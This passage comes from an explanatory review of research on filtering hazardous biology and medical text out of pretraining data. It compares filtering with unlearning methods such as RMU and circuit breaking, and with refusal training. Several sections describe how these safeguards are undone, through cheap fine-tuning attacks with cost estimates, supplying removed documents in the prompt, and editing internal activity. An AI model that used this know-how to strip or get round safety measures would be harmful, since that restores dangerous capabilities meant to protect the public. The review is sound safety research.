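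The 30-fold figure is also more reliable than the 7,000-fold figure, which seems to depend on extrapolating beyond the models that Rathi and Radford trained. In models trained this way, compute grows roughly with the square of model size, so their largest model used about 870 times as much compute as their smallest. An unfiltered model with one seven-thousandth of the largest model's compute would therefore be smaller than any they trained, while one with a thirtieth would be well within their range.

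Measuring by loss also favours token filtering, so Rathi and Radford's other tests of the 1.8-billion-parameter models are a useful check. After some training in answering multiple-choice questions, the filtered models scored close to chance on questions from Indian medical entrance exams and questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. They did about as well as the unfiltered model on subjects unrelated to medicine and biology.

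The researchers also trained versions of these models to chat, and used Claude Sonnet 4 to judge their answers to common health questions. Token filtering made the answers at least ten times less correct, and one answer described bone cysts as a type of bacteria. Document filtering had a weaker effect. Answers to ordinary non-medical requests did not get much worse. These results agree with the compute figure and are better evidence of whether the filter removed usable knowledge.

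### Does filtering keep working in larger models?

Rathi and Radford found that the slowdown grew with model size for both document and token filtering. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues found a similar trend in models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters (*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, 2026). For this part of their study, they compared models trained on everything with models trained on general text and virology papers, but no papers on cybersecurity or nuclear physics and no code in Lisp, a programming language that stood in for rare or proprietary software. They also converted loss into compute, but they report the fraction C_u / C, so a low number means the filter worked well.

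That fraction shrank for the removed subjects as the models grew, but the filtered models stayed about level with the unfiltered ones on general text and virology. One sensible explanation, which Roland and colleagues offer as speculation, is that a small model mostly learns how language works in general, and it can learn that from any text. A larger model would go on to learn facts about particular subjects, but a filtered one couldn't learn the facts missing from its data.

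The study adds evidence that filtering becomes more effective with scale, at least up to 5 billion parameters. It does not confirm the 7,000-fold figure, since it covers other subjects and filters by document. Roland and colleagues trained only one model of each kind at 2 and 5 billion parameters, and measured only loss. The 6.9-billion-parameter models in *Deep Ignorance* are larger, but they are all the same size, so they cannot show how the effect changes with scale. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) studies filtering in models trained on protein sequences.

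The trend could still reverse. Rathi and Radford warn that a sufficiently capable model might learn a dangerous subject from the few examples that a filter misses. A filter that catches 95% of the unwanted documents misses ten times as many in a corpus ten times as large, and a larger model may also learn more from each of them. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) make a related argument in *Beyond Data Filtering*. They draw on research on planted data, which found that the number of planted documents needed to influence a model stays roughly constant as models grow. If the same holds for documents that a filter misses, developers of larger models need more accurate filters to get the same protection.

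Small experiments show that a model can learn a lot from the unwanted text a filter misses. Shilov and colleagues trained a 64-million-parameter model on children's stories in English and Spanish while trying to filter out the Spanish. The model's Spanish improved quickly when even a small share of the Spanish stories got past the filter. In a harsher test with 800-million-parameter models, Roland and colleagues left half the training data unlabelled, so the filter passed any unwanted text in that half. The filtered models then predicted text on the unwanted subjects as well as an unfiltered model did after 85% of its training. No developer would knowingly use such a poor filter, but a filter could perform this badly on one kind of document without anyone noticing.

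Even a perfect filter might not be enough if a model can work out the missing knowledge from what remains. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists this as an open question, along with whether larger models need more extensive filtering. Experiments so far provide little evidence about this because their models were too weak to work out much science by reasoning. O'Brien and colleagues note that even other open models of similar size are more capable than theirs.

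Weak models also limit what the tests can measure. Someone trying to make a weapon would need help with planning, choosing methods and working out why an experiment failed. None of these studies tested a model on a task with many dependent steps, and small base models would have failed such a task with or without a filter. The results show that filtering can deprive a model of facts, which should make it less useful to an attacker. How much less useful depends on how much the attacker is held back by lacking facts that an unfiltered model would have supplied. Those facts are easier to replace if the model can search the web.

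### The cost to neighbouring science

The school and college biology scores in *Deep Ignorance* only partly measure this loss of legitimate knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues left virology and medical genetics out of both those scores and the scores for unrelated subjects, because the two fields overlap heavily with the hazardous questions. This is reasonable for separating wanted from unwanted knowledge, but it means the scores exclude the legitimate subjects that the filter was most likely to damage.

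As one would expect, token filtering in Rathi and Radford's 1.8-billion-parameter models slightly lowered scores in biology, the subject closest to the one removed, which the researchers wanted to keep. It did not affect scores in other sciences or the humanities.

Shilov and colleagues show most clearly how this damage spreads. They trained 254-million-parameter models on English Wikipedia and tried to remove biology, which made up 3.7% of the text. One filter removed only the articles that Wikipedia's topic classifier labelled as biology. A broader filter also removed articles on medicine and health, chemistry, and earth and the environment. The researchers trained all the models for the same number of steps and averaged the results over three runs.

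The narrow filter made the model worse at predicting text about medicine, chemistry and the environment, even though the corpus still contained every article labelled with those topics. The model had evidently been learning something useful about them from biology articles. The broader filter made the model even worse at these subjects, and worse at biology too. So the model had also been learning biology from articles on related subjects, and a developer who wanted to remove more of its biology knowledge would have to accept a greater loss of knowledge in those subjects.

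Both filters improved the model's predictions on culture, geography and history, because it spent more of its training on those subjects. An average over the remaining subjects could therefore stay the same while chemistry and medicine got worse. The experiment probably exaggerates the problem for a weapons filter, because biology as a whole is a much larger target than the parts relevant to weapons. It also uses small models and measures only loss.

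Anthropic's experience with its own models has led to disagreement about this drawback. In 2026, Jerry Wei, who works on preventing misuse at the company, explained why it had decided that filtering was not the right approach to chemical and biological weapons. He said that removing only very specific information had a relatively small effect on what the models could do, and that broader filtering gave mixed results. He expected that better results would require removing so much biology and chemistry that the models would become much less useful to scientists, and he was not sure the lower risk would be worth it. He also expected filtering to become less useful as models do more of their own research with tools. Anthropic instead relies on classifiers to detect dangerous requests and answers.

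Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, posted Wei's explanation for discussion as the reason Anthropic had come to think filtering was not that useful against this kind of misuse. Kyle O'Brien, one of two lead researchers on *Deep Ignorance*, replied that people should see more evidence before changing their minds in either direction. He asked how much dangerous ability had fallen compared with related knowledge, whether Anthropic had filtered with a simple word list or in several stages, and whether its tests resembled textbook questions or real tasks designed by experts. He also asked whether the company had run these experiments or extrapolated from simpler ones.

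O'Brien's most practical question was whether Anthropic had replaced the removed documents with harmless ones on related subjects. He said that in his own project, replacing the flagged documents with more general biology had prevented most of the loss of harmless knowledge. The scores in *Deep Ignorance* partly fit this. The weak-filter model, whose midtraining data included such replacements, scored 1.6 points higher on MMLU than the strong-filter model. But a difference that small between two single runs could be chance, and the whole exam is an imprecise measure of biology knowledge.

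Wei and O'Brien disagree less than they seem to. Wei's claim that narrow filtering has a small effect is consistent with the 2.9 points that Chen and colleagues measured, and O'Brien agrees that simple filters will struggle to filter precisely. Wei was judging whether filtering could make a highly capable commercial model unhelpful to someone building a weapon, when the company can also monitor how people use the model, while O'Brien studied open-weight models. Anyone can run those without monitoring, so a partial reduction in knowledge is more useful there. Wei gave no figures for how much scientific knowledge broader filtering would remove, and O'Brien's evidence comes from models too weak to help a working biologist much. It is therefore still not publicly known how much scientific knowledge a model as capable as current commercial ones would lose.

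O'Brien suggested that a company could avoid much of the trade-off by offering two models. Most people would use the filtered one, and biologists who registered in advance would get a version trained further on the removed text. Roland and colleagues consider separately trained models the ideal way to control access, but too expensive if a developer wants to restrict several subjects independently, since each combination would need its own training run. O'Brien's approach would take less computing because both models would start from the same filtered base. The company would still have to decide who counts as a legitimate biologist and keep the unrestricted model from leaking.

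## Whether a model can recognise and refuse what it was not taught

People will still ask a filtered model about the removed subject, and its developer will often want it to refuse. But a model that was never trained on text about a dangerous subject may not recognise that a question is leading toward it, and may try to answer.

Jeff Wu's *Filtering vs finetuning* (2021) sets out an early version of this worry, using racism as the example. Even if developers remove every racist document from the corpus, a user can ask for an essay defending a racist thesis, and a model that generalises well may write one. Wu preferred to keep the documents and train the model to argue against such a thesis, much as parents who want an anti-racist child should teach them about racism. Wu predicted that filtering would work less well as models got better at generalising.

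A missed refusal matters less if the model lacks the knowledge to help. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a model without bomb-making knowledge is unlikely to help someone make a bomb, even if it never refuses. But a model that lacks knowledge can also do harm by answering wrongly. Refusing would have been safer than the answer one of Rathi and Radford's filtered models gave when asked how adults usually get botulism, a dangerous form of food poisoning. It listed bullying, peer pressure and social media as causes.

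### Probing for the missing subject

Rathi and Radford first tested whether models trained without medical text could still tell it apart from other text. They used linear probes, the simple classifiers that other researchers have used to look for toxicity inside models. At each layer, a model represents a token as a list of numbers, h. A probe turns these into a probability:

P(medical) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w · h + b))

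The researchers fit w and b to about two million labelled tokens and leave the model unchanged. The probe can only draw a flat boundary between two groups of points, so if it works well, the model's activations must already separate medical text from the rest.

Probes on the filtered models were only slightly less accurate than probes on the unfiltered ones. Small token-filtered models did worst, but the gap closed as the models grew. A model can evidently represent that a text is medical without having learned medicine.

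A model that recognises a harmful request may still comply with it. *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026) describes three code-writing models that complied with about 97% to 98% of harmful requests after harmful fine-tuning. Probes on these models still ranked a harmful request above a harmless one more than 97% of the time. To find out whether filtered models can learn to refuse, researchers have to train them to do it.

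### Training filtered models to refuse

Rathi and Radford trained each of their 1.8-billion-parameter chat models to refuse common health questions in one sentence and to answer general requests normally. The general requests came from the Alpaca dataset, with medical ones removed. They then tested the models on new questions from both sets and used Claude Sonnet 4 to identify the refusals. They repeated the refusal training with three random seeds.

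The model trained with token removal, which replaces medical words with a placeholder, refused health questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, but refused ordinary requests no more often. The model trained with loss masking, which lets it read medical words without learning to predict them, refused slightly fewer health questions than the unfiltered model. The document-filtered model refused ordinary requests almost as often as health questions.

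This result is surprising and counts against the simplest version of the worry. But if token removal doubled the refusal rate, the unfiltered model refused at most half of the health questions, even though the researchers had just trained it to refuse them. The experiment therefore shows only how readily each model learned the rule from a fixed amount of training, and more training might shrink the gap. The researchers also didn't disguise the questions, as an attacker would, or separately test biology questions, which a model taught to refuse medical questions seems most likely to refuse by mistake.

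The poor result for document filtering depends partly on how the model has to refuse. In another version of the experiment, the researchers trained the models to produce a single special token instead of a written refusal. The document-filtered model then refused few ordinary requests, though it still did slightly worse than the unfiltered model on health questions. Token removal gave the best results in both versions.

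A study of toy models suggests one reason refusals might spread to ordinary requests. In *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning*, Bruijns, Rubruck and colleagues (2026) trained two-layer transformers to copy either the first or the last symbol of a string. The models had to infer from examples which one to copy. Some were trained on both tasks equally throughout, while others started with data that was 90% one task and moved gradually to an equal mix. The researchers then trained all the models to refuse one task and keep doing the other.

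The models that had practised both tasks equally also began refusing the permitted one, while the others mostly did not. Disabling the attention component in the second layer damaged both tasks in the equal-practice models. In the others, it wiped out one task but left accuracy on the other at 99%. Refusal training therefore seems to spread to the permitted task when that task depends on the same part of the network as the forbidden one. Document filtering might similarly leave a model using the same parts of the network for medicine and other subjects, since many of the kept documents contain some medical words. But Bruijns and colleagues changed the order of training, not the filter, so this is only a possibility.

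Token filtering also made it harder to tell one branch of medicine from another. Rathi and Radford trained probes to separate neurology papers from infectious disease papers. The probes did much worse on token-filtered models than on unfiltered or document-filtered ones, although all the models could distinguish either branch from non-medical text about equally well. A developer could therefore teach a token-filtered model to refuse medical questions in general, but might struggle to make it refuse one branch and discuss another. Rathi and Radford ran this test only on 61-million-parameter models, the smallest they compared. The gap in recognising medical text closed in larger models, so the gap in separating branches might too.

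### Familiar and unfamiliar words

The refusal results seem to conflict with the work on toxicity. Longpre and colleagues, Li and colleagues, and Maini and colleagues found that leaving out harmful text tended to make models worse at recognising it or less safe after later training.

Rathi and Radford suggest that token removal and toxicity filtering leave a model with different problems. After token removal, a question such as "What is the treatment for an arterial thrombus?" contains words that the model has hardly ever seen, so it only has to tell unfamiliar words from familiar ones to refuse. An insult such as "Nobody would notice if you stopped coming to work" uses only ordinary words, which survive a toxicity filter. The model has to recognise how the speaker is using them, and it may need to have read insults to do that.

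The differences between their models mostly fit this explanation. Token removal, the only method that completely hides the flagged words from the model, was also the only one that beat the unfiltered model. It is less clear why document filtering did worse than no filtering. Perhaps a model trained on a little medical text learns too little to understand the subject well, but enough that its vocabulary is no longer unfamiliar.

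Other researchers have found that models represent whether something is familiar, and that this affects whether they answer. *Do I Know This Entity?* (2024) identifies features inside a base model that respond to familiar or unfamiliar names. Strengthening the "unknown" feature in the chat version of Gemma 2 2B made it refuse almost every question, including one about a famous basketball player. *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (2026) reports a similar effect in the larger Gemma-4-12B. Shifting the model's internal activity towards "unfamiliar" made it refuse every question about well-known athletes, and shifting it the other way stopped it refusing questions about obscure or invented ones. Familiarity did not fully explain refusals, though, because it did not predict which of the unfamiliar names the model would refuse to discuss.

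In those experiments the model declined because it didn't know the answer, not because the answer would be harmful. Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) compared the two kinds of refusal in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*. They wrote 213 sets of four closely matched prompts. A set might include requests for an invented person's phone number and a real person's private number, plus a harmless version of each. In all six models they tested, both kinds of refusal shifted the model's internal activity in similar directions.

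However, when Son and colleagues used a probe trained to spot unanswerable questions to spot harmful ones, it was right only 58% to 63% of the time, where guessing would score 50%. A probe trained on harmful questions was right 80% to 86% of the time on unanswerable ones. Unfamiliarity is therefore a poor guide to harm in general. It may be enough for a model to refuse a subject that a filter has removed, but it would not help much with an insult made of everyday words. Son and colleagues tested ordinary unfiltered models, so their result supports Rathi and Radford's explanation only indirectly.

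Some medical questions also use everyday words. When Rathi and Radford asked how to tell a cold from Covid, all three of their filtered models confused the illness with low temperature, and one answered that a cold is "characterized by a lack of heat". The models had learned the word "cold" without its medical meaning. The word "Covid" might still have helped them recognise that the question was unfamiliar, but they might not recognise this in a question that mentions only a cold.

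### Knowledge and propensities

O'Brien and colleagues explain the conflict by distinguishing precise knowledge from propensities, which don't require such knowledge. Maini and colleagues and Li and colleagues had both suggested that a model sometimes has to understand harmful behaviour to avoid it. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that this is true only of propensities. A model that has never seen a town's bus timetable can't give the departure times, but it can still be rude about the buses, using words it learned from other text.

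This would also explain why Wu expected filtering to work less well as models improved, while Rathi and Radford found that it worked better. Wu was writing about racist essays, which mostly express an attitude, whereas Rathi and Radford were removing medical knowledge.

The success of filtering may depend on more than whether it targets facts or tendencies. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* reviews the evidence and concludes that filtering has built durable safeguards when it covered whole fields of science or engineering, but not when it covered niche scientific topics. Niche topics are as precise as any other knowledge, so precision doesn't explain the difference. A model can perhaps piece them together from neighbouring subjects. If so, filtering builds a durable safeguard only when the knowledge it removes is hard to reconstruct as well as precise.

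### Testing the two explanations

The two explanations are compatible because they concern different outcomes. O'Brien and colleagues mainly explain what a filter can suppress, while Rathi and Radford explain what a filtered model can learn to refuse. The explanations lead to the same predictions about medicine, which is factual and full of specialist words, and about everyday insults, which are neither. They lead to different predictions about facts that people can state in ordinary words and about tendencies that have their own vocabulary.

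| Material removed | Would filtering suppress it? (O'Brien and colleagues) | Would refusal be easy to teach? (Rathi and Radford) |
|---|---|---|
| How doctors treat blood clots | Yes | Yes |
| How to cheat at cards by dealing from the bottom of the pack | Yes | No |
| Abuse in the private slang of one web forum | No, the model could be abusive in other words | Yes, if the request uses the slang |
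| Talking down to people | No | No |

Researchers could test this directly by training a separate model for each kind of material, with that kind filtered out, plus an unfiltered model for comparison. They would measure whether each base model could still produce what the filter had removed, then give all the models the same refusal training and count the refusals. If O'Brien and colleagues are right, a base model's ability to produce the removed material should depend on whether that material is factual. The number of refusals should depend on whether the material's words are unfamiliar, if Rathi and Radford are right.

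Researchers could test the familiarity explanation much less expensively with Rathi and Radford's existing models. They could reword the health questions, for example by replacing "What causes angina?" with "Why does my chest hurt when I climb the stairs?" If the token-removal model then refused far fewer of them, while the unfiltered model refused about as many as before, the token-removal model must have been relying on unfamiliar words. Researchers could also ask questions about obscure but harmless subjects, which a model relying on unfamiliarity would probably refuse too.

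The answer matters for weapons-related biology, which may resemble the card-cheating example more than it resembles medicine as a whole. A dangerous question about a virus can share many words with a harmless one, and a narrow filter would leave most of those words in the corpus. O'Brien and colleagues did not train their filtered models to refuse requests, so their results don't show whether such a model could learn to recognise dangerous ones.

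## Exclusion compared with unlearning

Developers can also try to remove knowledge of a subject after a model has learned it, which researchers call unlearning. Unlearning takes far less computing than filtering a corpus and training again, and it needs labels for only a small amount of text. Its main weakness is that anyone who can change the model's parameters can usually restore the knowledge quickly. Restoring it takes longer in filtered models, but studies disagree about how much longer, and someone who already has the right text may be able to undo a filter with less than $100 of computing.

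### How unlearning works

*K-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for unlearning methods, divides them into those that change the model's parameters and those that leave the parameters unchanged and intervene while the model runs, for instance by corrupting the prompt or editing the model's internal activity. The second kind does little harm to general ability, but the knowledge may remain in the model, and someone who has downloaded the model can run it without the intervention. Methods that change the parameters are therefore a fairer comparison with filtering.

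These methods typically need example text from both the removed domain and the retained domain. One of the simplest, gradient difference, reverses the sign of the ordinary training loss for the removed domain:

L = L_retained − L_removed

Training lowers L, so the model gets worse at predicting the unwanted text while staying good at the rest.

Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) acts on the model's internal activity instead of its predictions. Let h(x) be the activity at a chosen layer when the model reads a text x, h₀(x) the activity of the original model on the same text, and r a fixed random pattern. In outline, RMU minimises

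L = ‖h(x_removed) − r‖² + ‖h(x_retained) − h₀(x_retained)‖²

The first term pushes the model's activations on text such as a virology paper towards a meaningless pattern, so the later layers receive little useful information. The second term keeps its activations on other text unchanged.

Circuit breaking also preserves the model's activity on retained text. On unwanted text, it trains the activity to be nearly at right angles to the original, so that h(x_removed) · h₀(x_removed) is close to zero. O'Brien and colleagues applied it to their 6.9-billion-parameter model by training small additional matrices at six layers. They also tried adding latent adversarial training, which disturbs the model's activity to bring out unwanted answers and then trains the model not to give them. Before any tampering, circuit breaking suppressed knowledge of hazardous biology about as well as filtering did.

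### Why the knowledge comes back

A model can stop giving an answer without losing the information behind it. In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) tested for this by fine-tuning a model on some of the facts that an unlearning method was supposed to have removed, then testing it on others that could not be guessed from the first group. If the method had erased the information, this training should not have helped, but it restored 88% of the accuracy that the model had before unlearning. Their results also suggest that many evaluations overstate how well unlearning works, because they use facts that researchers taught the model in a short extra round of fine-tuning, which seem easier to remove than facts from pretraining.

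In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) found that even perfect unlearning of a model's outputs would not be enough. They trained a 100-million-parameter model on English and Korean, and another of the same design on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to copy the English-only model's predictions in both languages until the two models' predictions were almost indistinguishable. As a control, they trained a randomly initialized network to copy the same predictions.

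These models made nearly the same predictions, which showed equally little knowledge of Korean. But when the researchers fine-tuned them on Korean text, the formerly bilingual model learned the language much faster than either the English-only model or the fresh network. They got the same result with arithmetic when the skill to remove was multiplication and division. The difference must therefore lie in the models' parameters.

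O'Brien and colleagues favour the explanation that fine-tuning mostly changes how a model uses its knowledge without removing it, so an attacker has only a shallow change to reverse. They add that little research has examined what deep and shallow ignorance look like inside a network.

Some researchers have tried to make post-training safeguards harder to undo. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2024) introduced TAR, a method designed to survive hundreds of fine-tuning steps. O'Brien and colleagues left TAR out of their comparison with filtering because it is delicate and requires a lot of compute. Other groups had also found that it resisted fine-tuning poorly and made models less fluent.

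### How much further training restores the knowledge

Filtering and unlearning can be compared by how much text on the removed subject a model must train on before it predicts such text as well as an unfiltered model does. Two studies measured this for both filtering and RMU. The table divides the amount that undid each filter by the amount that undid RMU, so a filter with a score of 2 took twice as much text to undo.

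| Study | Model | Subject | What the filter removed | Resistance relative to RMU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shilov and colleagues | 254 million parameters | Biology | Biology articles | 6.5 |
| Shilov and colleagues | 254 million parameters | Biology | Biology and related articles | 7 |
| Rathi and Radford | 1.8 billion parameters | Medicine | Whole documents | 1.5 |
| Rathi and Radford | 1.8 billion parameters | Medicine | Tokens, by loss masking | 3 |
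| Rathi and Radford | 1.8 billion parameters | Medicine | Tokens, by removal | 13 |

In the Wikipedia experiment, training on 13 million tokens of biology undid RMU, while undoing the two filters took 85 million and 92 million. The unfiltered model had trained on about 137 million tokens of biology, so undoing the broader filter took about two thirds of that amount and undoing RMU took less than a tenth. The RMU model mainly had to recover its knowledge of biology, rather than learn much of it from scratch as the filtered model did.

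The scores of 1.5 and 7 for document filtering are hard to reconcile. Rathi and Radford note that unwanted tokens often appear in otherwise harmless documents, so their document-filtered model may have learned some medicine before the attack. RMU's durability may also depend on how each team set it up. On this evidence, document filtering may sometimes be only slightly harder to undo than good unlearning.

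The gap between filtering and RMU widened as Rathi and Radford's models grew. With every method, larger models needed a smaller share of their pretraining compute to recover, but the share fell fastest with RMU. Before fine-tuning, RMU left the model much worse at predicting medical text than filtering did, but that advantage largely disappeared almost as soon as fine-tuning began.

O'Brien and colleagues ran longer attacks on larger models. They fine-tuned each model for 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens, which amounted to two passes through the collection of papers behind the WMDP biology test. They ran four versions of this attack and averaged the results. The filtered models were substantially more resistant than the models with circuit breaking. They report a more than tenfold improvement over post-training safeguards, but caution that fine-tuning attacks are hard to compare between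 studies.

Filtering came out worse in only one of the researchers' tampering tests, in which they directly altered the model's internal activity to make it answer multiple-choice questions correctly. The same attack failed in the cloze format, which never presents the options together, so the researchers suspect that it improved the model's test-taking rather than its knowledge of biology.

Fine-tuning the models on ordinary Wikipedia articles quickly made circuit breaking ineffective, even though the articles had nothing to do with dangerous biology. The same fine-tuning did not change the filtered models' scores on hazardous biology. A company that fine-tunes a model with circuit breaking on its own documents could therefore remove the safeguard by accident.

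The most important practical difference between filtering and unlearning is probably how much of the missing knowledge an attacker has to supply. With an unlearned model, the attacker needs only a sample of it, or sometimes none, because the rest is still in the parameters. A filtered model has to learn the knowledge, so the attacker has to find text that contains it.

### The protein-model study

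*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* gives the most detailed account of what it takes to undo a filter. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, several of them at the UK AI Security Institute, studied models that read a protein as a string of letters, one for each amino acid. These models learn by filling in hidden letters, and biologists use them to predict, for example, how a mutation will affect a protein. Developers usually release them with open weights. A model that handles viral proteins well could help people develop vaccines, but it could also help them design a more dangerous virus.

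The researchers trained models with the ESM-2 design at five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, each on about 315 billion tokens. They used four nested exclusions. The narrowest removed proteins from viruses that infect humans (0.11% of entries). The second removed proteins from all viruses that infect eukaryotes (organisms such as animals, plants and fungi), and the third removed all viral proteins. The widest also removed non-viral proteins that closely resemble viral ones, for a total of 4.8% of entries. At 3 billion parameters, they trained only an unfiltered model and models with the two widest exclusions.

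Filtering made the models worse at predicting viral proteins but changed their loss on other proteins by no more than 0.008 at any size. In another test, the models ranked mutations by their likely effects, and the researchers compared these rankings with laboratory measurements. On viral proteins, the unfiltered model's correlation with the measurements rose by 0.196 from the smallest size to the largest, while that of a model trained without viral proteins rose by only 0.071. On non-viral proteins, both correlations rose by about 0.23. Filtering therefore blocked most of the benefit of a larger model on viral proteins and almost none of it on other proteins.

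The models also had to predict which distant parts of a protein touch when it folds. Precision on viral proteins fell by 1.6 percentage points at 150 million parameters and 2.8 points at 3 billion, while precision on other proteins rose slightly in the largest models. Together, the three tests extend to protein data the trend that Rathi and Radford, and Roland and colleagues, found in language models.

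The filter's effect varied widely between virus families, which these averages don't show. At 3 billion parameters, retroviruses, the family that includes HIV, accounted for roughly three quarters of the extra loss on viral proteins. The unfiltered model predicted that family best, so filtering had the most room to worsen its predictions there. For some other families, the filter barely changed the mutation rankings. A developer who looked only at the average could easily overestimate the protection against a particular virus.

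Narrow exclusions worked better here than the research on language models might suggest. At 650 million parameters, the widest filter removed 42 times as many entries as the narrowest but increased the loss on viral proteins by only 1.6 times as much. When a filter covered only some viral families, the model's predictions for the others mostly stayed the same. These models apparently needed examples from a family to learn it well, which makes it harder for them to infer what a filter removed.

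Maiwald and colleagues then fine-tuned the filtered models on the missing proteins. They measured how many exaFLOPs (billions of billions of arithmetic operations) it took to match the unfiltered model of the same size. The table gives their results for the widest filter. The dollar figures are based on their assumptions that an H100 costs $4 an hour and runs at 34% of its maximum speed.

| Parameters | To restore prediction of viral proteins | Approximate cost | To restore ranking of viral mutations |
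|---|---|---|---|
| 8 million and 35 million | under 0.04 exaFLOPs | under $0.15 | under 0.15 exaFLOPs |
| 150 million | 0.29–0.44 | $1–1.50 | under 0.15 |
| 650 million | 4.1–4.6 | $14–15 | 0.6–1.2 |
| 3 billion | 14–24 | $47–79 | 4.8–7.1 |

Larger models needed more fine-tuning to recover, but still very little. Restoring the largest model took at most 1.4 billion tokens, less than 0.5 per cent of its pretraining. Recovery made the models slightly worse on non-viral proteins, but at 650 million parameters this decline was less than a tenth of the improvement on viral proteins. When the researchers later trained the recovered 3-billion-parameter model to predict laboratory measurements, it performed almost exactly like a model pretrained on unfiltered data.

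These results and Rathi and Radford's are both compatible with larger filtered models needing more training to recover, though they appear to conflict on whether larger models recover more easily. Rathi and Radford gave larger models more pretraining, and the share of it needed for recovery fell as model size increased. Maiwald and colleagues gave every model the same amount of pretraining, and the share rose. The falling share in Rathi and Radford's study can still mean more training in total, because it is a share of a larger amount of pretraining.

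Harmless fine-tuning recovered some ability too. The researchers trained the largest filtered model on measurements of non-viral mutations, which the filter had allowed. This closed 63% of its original gap to the unfiltered model on viral mutations, but only 33% on a separate set of measurements. The same training also improved the unfiltered model, so the filtered one remained behind. This result is less favourable to filtering than the one O'Brien and colleagues got with Wikipedia articles, probably because the new data trained the model on the task used to test it.

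The researchers trained each model only once, used a single design that is relatively weak on viral proteins, and stopped at less than a third of the original ESM-2's training steps. The effect of filtering was still growing at that point, so longer training might have made it larger. Their tests measure how accurately the models predict, and nobody has worked out how a given loss of accuracy changes the risk of misuse.

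### Evo 2 and ESM3-open

Two released biological models already rely on exclusions like these. The developers of ESM3-open, a protein model, left a large set of viral proteins out of its training data. According to Maiwald and colleagues, this substantially weakened its predictions about viral mutations and did little harm elsewhere. The developers of Evo 2, a genome model, left out the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes.

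*Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (Wei, Che and colleagues, 2025) tested the seven-billion-parameter version of Evo 2. Further training on a single chip restored part of the excluded ability within hours. The model improved on close relatives of the viruses in the training data, but much less on distant ones. About 29 hours of H100 time raised the correlation between the model's mutation rankings and laboratory results from 0.034 to 0.164, much closer to the correlation for an unfiltered protein model.

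Wei and colleagues also found that a simple probe could predict the effects of viral mutations from Evo 2's internal activity without fine-tuning. The model had apparently learned patterns from other organisms that also apply to viruses. Without an unfiltered Evo 2 for comparison, however, the results cannot show how much the exclusion removed or whether the recovery was complete. The protein study avoids this problem by using paired models.

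### Is computing or data the obstacle?

Maiwald and colleagues estimate that someone could undo the safeguard in *Deep Ignorance* for less than $100. O'Brien and colleagues reported that their fine-tuning attacks took about 17 hours on two H200 chips. Maiwald and colleagues interpret this as the total for all four runs, and estimate that a single run changing every parameter would take about ten chip-hours, or $50 at $5 per chip-hour.

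A rough count of operations supports this estimate. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so one run needs

6 × 6.9 billion × 305 million ≈ 12.6 exaFLOPs

At the speed that Maiwald and colleagues assume for an H100, this would take a little over ten hours and cost about $42. The price of the attack therefore seems right, but this much training may not fully reverse the effects of filtering. O'Brien and colleagues say their models resisted 10,000 steps of training, whereas Maiwald and colleagues treat that amount as enough to recover the lost performance. Even if the filtered models had not fully caught up by then, a few thousand more steps would add little to the cost, as O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge.

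O'Brien and colleagues argue that an attacker's main obstacle would be getting good data. Their own attack used 24,453 documents from the WMDP project, whose datasets and test cost more than $200,000 to produce. They suggest that collecting comparable material could cost tens of thousands of dollars and require considerable expert help, and that truly dangerous material would be even harder to collect. They chose not to release the documents their filter removed.

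The $200,000 figure is weak evidence for this. It includes the cost of the test, whose questions experts had to write, and many of the documents are published papers that the WMDP team did not have to write. The dataset also has to be collected only once, and anyone who later gets a copy avoids that cost. Collecting data is barely an obstacle for protein models, because most of the relevant sequences are public, and Maiwald and colleagues exclude the cost of finding them from their estimate for that reason.

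The argument is stronger for knowledge that is scarce or that only an expert could pick out from the surrounding literature. An attacker without that expertise might collect the wrong papers, and O'Brien and colleagues did not test how well fine-tuning works on a poorly chosen collection. They say that how the effort put into a dataset changes its effect on a model is not well understood. Researchers could study this by fine-tuning the released filtered models on collections of different quality about a harmless subject.

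The two claims are compatible, since one is about how much computing is needed and the other is about how hard the data is to get. Computing is clearly not much of a barrier at this model size. How long a filter lasts depends mostly on how hard it is to get the missing text, which will vary by subject.

### Supplied documents and combined defences

Someone who has the missing text may be able to put it in the prompt instead of fine-tuning the model on it. O'Brien and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 multiple-choice questions from the abstracts of biology papers. An expert should know the answers, while a non-expert should find the questions hard without the abstract and trivial with it. When the researchers put the abstract in the prompt, the filtered models and the unfiltered one all did well, which shows that the filtered models could still understand text about the facts that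 filtering had removed.

A model that can search the web could therefore find what its developers left out. O'Brien and colleagues point out that the model would then add less to what a person could do alone, because the person could run the same search. This is reassuring for simple facts, but less so for a capable model that can combine many papers into a plan, which their test did not cover. A company that keeps its model's parameters private could make use of this weakness by giving trusted users access to a database of restricted documents and letting everyone else use the filtered model without it.

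Circuit breaking protects against supplied documents because it disrupts the model's processing of dangerous text, whatever the source. Filtered models with circuit breaking often failed to answer even when the prompt included the abstract. Adding circuit breaking also made filtered models more resistant to attacks that use prompts containing example questions and answers, or that directly change the model's internal activity. Against fine-tuning attacks, the combination was at most slightly better than filtering alone.

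None of the models withstood being fine-tuned and then given documents. This is unsurprising, since fine-tuning removes circuit breaking, which was all that had stopped the models from using the documents. Combining filtering with circuit breaking should be more useful to a company that controls access to its model than to one that releases the weights.

### Confining knowledge to removable parameters

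Filtering requires a developer to decide before training what to leave out, and the model still learns from any text the classifier misses. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024) proposed an alternative in *Gradient Routing*. The model trains on everything, but text on the unwanted subject mainly changes a reserved group of parameters, which the developer can delete later.

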